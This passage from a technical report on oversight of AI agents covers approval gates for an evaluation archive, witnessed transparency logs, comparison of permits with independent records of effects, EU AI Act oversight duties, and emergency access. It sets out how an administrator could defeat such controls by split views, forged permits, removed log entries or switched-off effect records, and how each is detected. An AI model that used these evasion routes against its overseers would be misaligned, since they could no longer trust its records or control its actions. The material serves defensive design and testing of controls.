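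Readers can expose a split view by comparing the tree heads they have received, a practice researchers call gossip. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, found that gossip helps identify a log that presents inconsistent histories. But it also found an attack that hides entries from the monitor who checks the log, even when the ordinary user is protected. *Fortress* (2026) considers whether people could compare tree heads through existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app. For the archive gate, the auditor, the outside lawyer and the board member could email one another the latest tree head every evening. This would take little effort, but they might not discover the forged permit until a day after the copy was made.

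Witnesses make the comparison before anyone relies on the log. A witness is an independent party that keeps a record of the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof between the two. The executing service and the auditor reject any head without enough witness signatures. A witness receives only hashes, so the company can keep the permits private.

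Let N be the number of witnesses and w the number whose signatures a reader requires. Two conflicting heads need 2w signatures in total. Each of the N witnesses can honestly contribute only one, so at least

2w − N

witnesses must have signed both. With three signatures required from five witnesses, a single dishonest witness is enough for a split view. Requiring four raises this to three dishonest witnesses, and the log can still run while one witness is offline. If two are offline, the archive copy has to wait.

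Witnesses sign the log's head without judging its contents, so they would sign one that includes a forged permit. They also need to be independent of the administrator, since five witnesses on servers that the platform administrator manages would provide no more protection than one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's domain may reveal tampering but does not remove the need to trust the operator.

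### Standards and witness services in 2026

A company could build this arrangement on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service registers it and returns a receipt that others can verify. In the archive example, the enclave would be the issuer, the permit would be the statement, and the executing service would require the receipt.

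Other parts were still unfinished in late November. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* document list, the standard interface for submitting statements was with the editors, and a receipt format for Microsoft's CCF was due for review on 17 December. The list also contains dozens of related drafts, including proposals for recording agents' approvals, permits issued before an action, and the completeness of evidence logs. Most come from individuals, and anyone may submit one, so the IETF has not necessarily endorsed a draft that a vendor claims to follow.

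Public witnesses are not ready for a system like the archive gate either. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a testing witness and a staging witness, both run on a best-effort basis. The staging witness handled 50,000 logs in a load test, but in late November the production witness had no launch date. Google was still preparing its own production witness in April. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service will probably run into bugs and that nobody will be paged if it goes down.

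For now, a company can use these services for tests, but it should arrange its own witnesses for production. The auditor's firm, the outside lawyer's firm and a business partner could each run a small server. Each would also have to protect a signing key and respond to outages, which is a modest burden for an accounting firm and a larger one for a lawyer with no technical staff.

### Recording the effect

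The comparison needs both the permits and a record of what happened, from a source that the administrator does not control. Zhao gives the example of a mail gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through. For the archive, the equivalent might be the cloud provider's log of every read of the file, sent directly to an account that the auditor controls. The company has to check who can switch this log off, since a cloud engineer often can.

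Recording reads is better than recording arrivals, because the administrator can choose where a copy is sent. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it to a log with witnesses. The owner can then reconstruct the agent's actions without trusting the agent or its operator. These receipts would provide strong evidence of copies sent to the auditor's storage, but not of a copy sent to the administrator's own server, which would send no receipt.

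Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record adds by keeping a ledger, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model. A program compared this ledger with the harness's record to find missing and invented entries. Using rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. In a larger test with five record formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations.

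People who read the record alone did much worse. A panel of annotators noticed 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of clean ones. The best language models did only a little better, except when they also raised many more false alarms. The annotators read records of coding tasks rather than approvals, but the result suggests that a company should use a program to compare the two records and have people investigate only the mismatches.

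None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, so the company has to add the second record.

### Comparing copies with permits

The program matches each recorded copy with a permit for the same file and destination that was valid at the time, and uses each permit only once. It then looks for anything left over.

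| Result | Innocent explanation | Possible override |
|---|---|---|
| A copy has no permit | The permit log lost an entry | Somebody used the storage credential directly |
| A permit has no copy | The network failed | Somebody removed the copy from the record of effects |
| Two copies have the same permit | The service retried after a crash | Somebody restored old data to reuse an approval |
| The copy and the permit name different destinations | An address changed its format | Somebody changed the destination after the approval |

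Suppose the storage record for September lists 12 copies and the log contains 12 permits. The program matches 11 of the copies to permits. The remaining copy went to an unknown account and has no permit. The remaining permit has no copy because the copy failed while the auditor's storage was offline. A reviewer who compared only the totals would miss the forced copy, because the failed one makes the totals equal.

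The program should check every copy, not just a sample. If it checks a random share s of all copies, the chance of finding at least one of x forced copies is

1 − (1 − s)ˣ.

A 5% sample finds a single forced copy 5% of the time and at least one of twenty 64% of the time. An administrator who wants the archive needs only one copy. Checking every recorded copy finds every recorded mismatch, and verifying a million receipts would take about two and a half minutes at the speed Kodathala and colleagues measured on a laptop. Sampling is more useful for questions that need a person, such as whether the approvers had a good reason to agree.

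The main drawback of comparing records from two systems is false alarms. The systems' clocks may differ by a few seconds, and a large copy may appear as several smaller ones. The team should decide how to treat such cases before comparing real data, because an administrator who writes the exceptions afterwards could add one that exempts a forced copy. Planned emergency access should leave its own signed entry so that the comparison program can recognise it.

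### What standards and law require

Control AU-9 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. Optional enhancements include storing logs on a separate system, protecting them with cryptography, and requiring two people to approve their deletion. Without the enhancements, a company could comply with AU-9 even if its platform administrator can rewrite every entry, because that administrator is authorised to manage the log.

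AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for them, performed the actions the organisation selects. A signature from the lawyer's security key is good evidence of this, and stronger than an entry in a keyed chain.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An agent that manages a company's internal files may fall outside both groups. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, so a system could meet the duty with a log that its own administrator controls.

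In September 2026, a more detailed international standard on AI system logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Zhao also examined an IETF draft on the identity of AI agents, which requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log with only these fields would record that an agent copied a file but not where the file went, so the September comparison could not be used to distinguish an approved destination from the administrator's.

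Keeping detailed records can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. The aiAuthZ gateway therefore stores sensitive content encrypted and erases it when its retention period ends. The hashes remain, so an auditor can still verify the chain and see the outcome of each decision.

### Who reads the log

The outside reader must receive the permit log and the record of effects by routes that don't let the administrator edit them. The reader must also have obtained the enclave's and the witnesses' public keys independently, since an administrator who supplies false keys can make forged permits pass verification. Finally, the reader must be able to reach someone with the authority to act, such as the board, without going through the administrator's manager.

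An accounting firm, the board member from the root quorum or a customer with a stake in the outcome could do this. The auditor who receives the archive could too, but they would then have to report an unapproved copy sent to their own storage. From 2028, the auditors required by Illinois's SB 315 could also do it. A company covered by that law should ask whether the audit includes the approval gate and how often the auditor will check it, because an annual review would discover a forced copy months too late.

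The company can test the whole arrangement with an unannounced drill. A tester with the administrator's privileges copies a harmless file using the storage credential, and a board member times how long the outside reader takes to call. In further drills, the tester removes a permit from the log, gives two witnesses different histories, and switches off the record of effects. The reader should notice each time, including when a record stops arriving.

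### When detection comes too late

Detection prevents lasting harm only if somebody can act before the effect becomes permanent. Let t₁ be the delay before the record reaches the reader, t₂ the delay before the comparison runs, t₃ the time needed to respond, and T the time before nobody can undo the effect. The company needs

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ < T.

If a bank holds a payment for 24 hours and the comparison runs every hour, the company has most of a day to cancel it. A daily comparison is enough for a deleted file if backups last 30 days and the administrator cannot delete them too. T is close to zero for the evaluation archive and for a model's published weights, because nobody can recall either.

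A company can sometimes lengthen T. The executing service could send the archive encrypted, and the outside lawyer could release the decryption key an hour later, once the comparison has found a valid permit. This delays a legitimate copy by an hour and requires the lawyer to be available. It also works only if the company already stores the archive encrypted and keeps the key from the administrator, who could otherwise use the forgotten credential to send out a readable copy.

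## Emergencies, lost keys and the power to stop

Every safeguard so far gives somebody a way to delay or block the archive copy. A blocked copy normally causes some delay, but during a flood or an outage it may do far more harm, and staff will then look for a way around the gate.

### Stopping takes one person, approving takes two

A gate can require fewer people to refuse an action than to approve it. In the archive example, two approvers must sign before a copy can run, but the company can let any one of them refuse it. It can also let a duty engineer pause the agent and let the administrator shut down the platform. None of these powers helps anyone force an approval, because the executing service does nothing without a permit.

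Let s be the number of people who can stop the agent, and a the chance of reaching any one of them. If they are independent, the chance of reaching at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ˢ.

Suppose the chance a of reaching any one person is only 0.5 at night. If six people can each stop the agent, the company can reach at least one of them 98% of the time, but it can reach two of its three approvers only 50% of the time. But any of the six can also stop the agent wrongly. If an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of them during a year, the chance of at least one false stop is about 11%. For the archive this risk is reasonable, since a false stop causes a delay of a few hours and a false approval releases the archive permanently.

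The stop function should leave the logs running. Otherwise an administrator could shut everything down, including the record of file reads, and then copy the archive with a forgotten credential. A refusal should end the request, so the agent has to submit a new one with a new identifier. One person can safely lift a routine pause, because every waiting action still needs its signatures. If somebody paused the gate because they suspected an intruder, restarting it should require a quorum, since the intruder may hold the account that can restart it.

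### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Since it uses the word "override", a vendor might cite it as a reason to give administrators a force-approve function. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as amended in 2026. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system, to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and to interpret its output. They also need two powers to act:

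- Under point (d), they can decide not to use the system, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
- Under point (e), they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Both are powers over the AI system. In the archive example, the agent's request is the system's output, so an approver who refuses the request disregards that output. An administrator who forces the copy after the approvers have refused overrides people, and Article 14 does not require anyone to have that power.

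The harder case is an AI system whose output is itself a refusal, such as a hiring system that rejects an applicant. A recruiter overrides the rejection by inviting the applicant, and a gate might hold the invitation until two recruiters sign. The text doesn't require that one recruiter be able to do this alone, so the two-person rule seems compatible with it, although a court could read the text more strictly. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial commentary, argues that staff will not use an override if they have to escalate to a second team. That is a good reason to have both signatures come from people who work with the system every day, but it doesn't justify letting an administrator sign for both of them.

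Under Article 14, an organisation using a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition at a distance, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A button that let one administrator force an approval would break this rule. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

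These duties, like the logging duty in Article 12, do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which set these dates, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the high-risk rules, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains, but kept AI in toys, lifts and medical devices under them.

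### When stopping does harm

Stopping everything in a system does not always leave it in a safe state. If somebody interrupts the archive copy halfway, the auditor has part of a sensitive file, which somebody then has to delete. If somebody stops an agent during a database move, after it has deleted the old tables but before it has written the new ones, the company loses data.

Lecture slides from the University of Auckland describe a data centre that used marine diesel engines as backup generators because they took up less space. Ships cool such engines with seawater, but this data centre was far from the sea and used water from a large cistern. When the cistern was empty, the engines' thermal cut-outs shut them down. Management had the cut-outs disabled, risking the engines because they hoped to keep the computers running for another five or ten minutes, which might be enough to outlast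 an outage. People who depend on a machine may disable its stop mechanism if they disagree with those who installed it about which outcome is worse.

Organisations often know little about what a complete stop would do. *Appropriate patient treatment without ICT?* (Norwegian Board of Health Supervision, 2021) surveyed 17 hospitals and found that they had prepared many risk analyses of changes to their computer systems but few overall assessments of losing all of them.

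For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit on each approval request, after which the system can notify secondary reviewers, escalate to management or fall back to a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". If blocking is dangerous, the approvers can sign a different fallback in advance. For an agent that controls a server room's cooling, they could sign an action record that sets every fan to full speed and hands control to the engineer on site. Anyone on duty could then trigger it, because the approvers have already agreed to that exact action. An attacker who triggered it falsely would waste some electricity. The signed fallback needs an expiry date, and the team has to revise it whenever the equipment changes.

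### The case for emergency access

A fallback signed in advance covers only emergencies that somebody foresaw. Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is a planned exception to the normal approval rule for emergencies that nobody foresaw. For example, a faulty update might make the enforcement point reject every signature, including the signatures on its own fix. Two approvers might be on the same flight when their signatures are needed. A deployed model might start giving dangerous instructions while the correction waits for a signature.

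Another argument for a planned exception is that, without one, a conscientious engineer may keep their own copy of the storage credential for emergencies. A planned exception at least has rules and leaves a record.

The argument against an emergency exception is that people tend to use it routinely if it saves time. Hospitals have long dealt with this problem because doctors sometimes need a patient's record before anyone can grant them access.

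Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital whose patient-record system relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used the exceptions so often and widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. No one could realistically audit the log for misuse because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative. The *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* summarises a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users authorised themselves to open patient records, and staff opened about half of 100,000 records this way. A student simulation, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, found that checking even a few percent of such entries at a large hospital would be a very large job.

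In Australia, clinicians can override the access controls a patient has placed on their national health record in an emergency. The Australian National Audit Office found that monthly use of this function rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The increase alone proves little, because the government was extending the system to nine in ten Australians at the time, and emergency access still accounted for only about 0.1% of all access. It is more telling that only 8.2% of the emergency uses opened a record with such controls, which means clinicians had nothing to override in the rest.

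The Australian and Norwegian rates probably differ so much because few Australians restrict their records, so staff there rarely run into a restriction. If the archive gate required two signatures for every routine file operation, the company should expect a rate closer to Norway's.

The same thing happens with medicine cabinets on hospital wards, which nurses can override to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. Studies collected in the review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* describe frequent overrides that were not urgent. The causes include confusion about what the rules permit and inconveniences such as queues. One suggested remedy is to have doctors write prescriptions on time, which removes the reason for the override.

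### How Google keeps the exception rare

Google (2024) reports that emergency access to its most sensitive production services is extremely rare. An engineer who needs it must cite an ongoing emergency, and another authorised person must approve the request. The access typically lasts less than a day, and a security team reviews every grant. Engineers can do most maintenance without emergency access, through tools that offer a fixed set of commands and require a second person for the risky ones.

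Google makes one exception, for when its staff are locked out of the machines. One person can then log in alone with special keys, which Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. The system records everything typed in the session. This is an override path by the standard of "no single person by any route", and Google keeps it despite having far more staff to call on than most companies.

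This is Google's own account, and other Google engineers are more cautious about such recordings. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, points out that a knowledgeable insider can evade many session-recording tools and that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. They also warn that without a culture of careful review, audits become rubber stamps and break-glass use becomes routine. They recommend that a team discuss last week's emergency uses at its regular meeting, since colleagues can tell whether somebody really needed an unusual resource. A task that keeps requiring emergency access needs a safer tool of its own.

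### Four designs for the archive gate

A company can choose not to offer an emergency route. Norway's health portal, Helsenorge, takes this approach for patients who block access to their records. Its page *What does ‘sharing health information’ mean?* says the block will always apply, "even in an emergency". Those patients bear the risk of their own choice, but in a company, the person who decides against an emergency route may not be the one harmed by its absence.

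An emergency quorum replaces the usual approvers with other people who are on call. Suppose the company appoints the board member, the outside lawyer and two duty managers, and any two of the four can sign. If each can be reached 90% of the time, the company can get two signatures 99.6% of the time. The emergency route also gives an attacker more targets. If each person has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the risk of a forced approval rises from 0.12% to about 0.35%. The gate must count the two groups separately, because accepting any two of all seven people would raise the risk to about 0.8%. Like a rule change, the emergency route should need at least as many signatures as the normal quorum.

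Under a third design, one person announces an action publicly and it runs after a fixed delay, say 72 hours, unless somebody objects. This design extends Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of holding a powerful user's change for a day. It is too slow for an emergency such as a fire, but it could help if two approvers had left the company and the third was in hospital. An attacker would announce the action just before a public holiday or try to suppress the announcement. The executing service should therefore start the delay only when the announcement is in the log and the witnesses have signed it.

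The last design lets one person act immediately but automatically notifies somebody outside. Australia's health record system sends such a notice to its operator. OAIC's *Handling of personal information*, an assessment by the country's privacy regulator, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used emergency access in 2022. Of those that answered, 65% said they had not used it, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. The operator's record was far more complete than their own, which is a good argument for sending the notice outside. But somebody still has to act on the notice. In the earlier audit, the operator had asked providers to explain each use, and some never replied. Others gave answers that indicated possible breaches of the law, but the operator had reported none of these to the regulator.

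| Design | Delay | Availability | Likely abuse | Claims it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency route | Until the normal quorum signs | Fails if the approvers are unreachable | Staff keep private copies of credentials | All three |
| Separate emergency quorum | Minutes to an hour | High, if people are on call | Somebody invents an emergency to hurry the signers | All three, if at least two people must sign |
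| Access after a public delay | Days | High, unless somebody objects | Somebody waits for a holiday, or objects to everything | Only "not without being noticed" |
| Immediate access with outside notice | None | Very high | The exception becomes routine, or a thief uses it | Only "not without being noticed" |

The last two designs have a force function that one person can use, so the claims that no such function exists and that nobody can force an approval alone are false for them. The remaining claim holds only if the administrator cannot suppress the notice, so the executing service should wait for proof that the notice has gone out before it acts.

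With any of these designs, the emergency approval should cover only one action record. In Australia, emergency access to a patient's record lasts up to five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need that long, but an administrator with five days of unrestricted access to outside storage could copy all the company's data there.

### A burst pipe at two in the morning

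At 02:10 on a Sunday, a pipe bursts above the company's server room. The evaluation archive and its only backup are in that room, and the duty engineer expects the storage to fail within an hour. The administrator asks to copy the archive to storage the company rents elsewhere, which will take 20 minutes. The company lawyer signs, but the head of evaluations is on a flight and the security engineer is asleep.

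| Time | With an emergency quorum | With immediate access and notice |
|---|---|---|
| 02:15 | The gate sends the request to the three approvers | The notice goes to the auditor and the board member, and the copy starts |
| 02:25 | Only the lawyer has signed, so the gate alerts the emergency group | The copy is half finished |
| 02:35 | The board member phones the building's security guard, who confirms the leak | The copy is complete |
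| 02:40 | The board member and a duty manager have signed, and the copy starts | |
| 03:00 | The copy is complete | |
| 03:10 | The storage fails | The storage fails |
| 07:30 | | The board member wakes up and reads the notice |

Both designs save the archive. If the storage had failed at 02:40, only immediate access would have saved it.

Now suppose a thief has stolen the administrator's account and reports a leak that doesn't exist. The executing service cannot distinguish this request from one made during a real leak. Under the emergency quorum, the guard reports that the floor is dry, so the board member refuses. With immediate access, the service sends the archive to the thief by 02:35, almost five hours before anyone reads the notice.

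For this archive, the emergency quorum is the better choice. If the archive were lost, the company could probably recreate it by rerunning the evaluations, at some expense, but it could never recall a stolen copy. Immediate access suits actions that somebody can undo the next morning, such as restarting a service. A thief will choose a story that leaves no time for questions, so the emergency signers need an independent way to check it, which here is the guard's phone number.

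Better still, the company could keep an encrypted backup in another building and store its key elsewhere. A burst pipe could then damage only the hardware, and nobody would need emergency access.

### Lost devices and departed approvers

Approvers will lose devices more often than they face emergencies such as burst pipes. Lecture slides from Columbia University's *Authentication Systems* note that people lose tokens and break their phones, so every real service needs a way to recover, and that in many situations it has to guard against corrupt insiders. Recovery is particularly awkward for hardware-signed approvals because the lawyer cannot back up a non-extractable key, whether it is in a security key or a phone running Countersign.

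When an approver loses a key, a help desk usually resets the account and enrols a new device. A help desk worker who can do this for two approvers can force an approval, like an administrator who could reset every device. An approver who could reset one colleague's device could also force an approval by adding a false signature to their own. Temporary codes and recovery email addresses create the same problem if an administrator controls them.

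For the archive gate, recovery could work like this:

1. The lawyer reports the loss, and any duty engineer suspends the key at once. One person can safely do this because it only takes a signature away.
2. The lawyer switches to a spare device, which the company enrolled on the first day and keeps in a different building.
3. Two members of the root quorum meet the lawyer in person and check the attestation of a replacement device.
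4. Three root members sign a new configuration that adds the replacement and removes the lost key. It takes effect after the usual seven days, during which the lawyer uses the spare.

The software must not lower the quorum when somebody suspends a key. If it required a majority of active keys, an administrator could suspend two of the three approvers' keys and leave the third approver able to approve alone. It also has to count people rather than keys, or the lawyer could approve twice by signing with both devices. The spare could be stolen too, so it needs its own PIN and has to be kept where somebody would notice if it went missing.

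When an approver leaves the company, a duty engineer suspends both of that person's keys on the last day, and the root quorum enrols a successor with new devices. Handing over the old device would save a week, but the log would attribute the successor's approvals to somebody who had left. The enforcement point checks the approver list just before each action, so the suspension also cancels any signature the departed approver left on a waiting request. The company should enrol the successor in advance where it can, because if only two approvers remain, no copy can proceed while either is away.

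If three of the five root members lost both their main and spare devices, nobody could change the rules. The company would have to build a new gate and ask the operator of the executing service to trust its key. Whoever can grant that request can install a gate with any rules, so the operator should require two of its own staff to agree, confirm the request with the board in person, and notify the outside reader of the log a week before switching to the new gate.

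Written procedures are not enough. In the Australian survey, 89 clinics and pharmacies had a policy on recording each emergency access, and almost half kept no such records. The company should rehearse them at least twice a year, once at night, with a harmless file.

| Rehearsal | Result that shows the procedure works |
|---|---|
| Declare one approver's device lost without warning | The approver signs with the spare within an hour, and the lost device no longer works |
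| Give a tester the help desk's privileges | The tester cannot enrol a device for anyone |
| Suspend two of the three approvers | The gate still demands two signatures and refuses the copy |
| Announce a false emergency at 03:00 | The emergency signers check the story and refuse |
| Ask a new duty engineer to stop the agent in the middle of a task | The engineer finds the control, the task halts in its planned safe state, and the logs keep running |
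| Use emergency access once | The outside reader calls to ask why |
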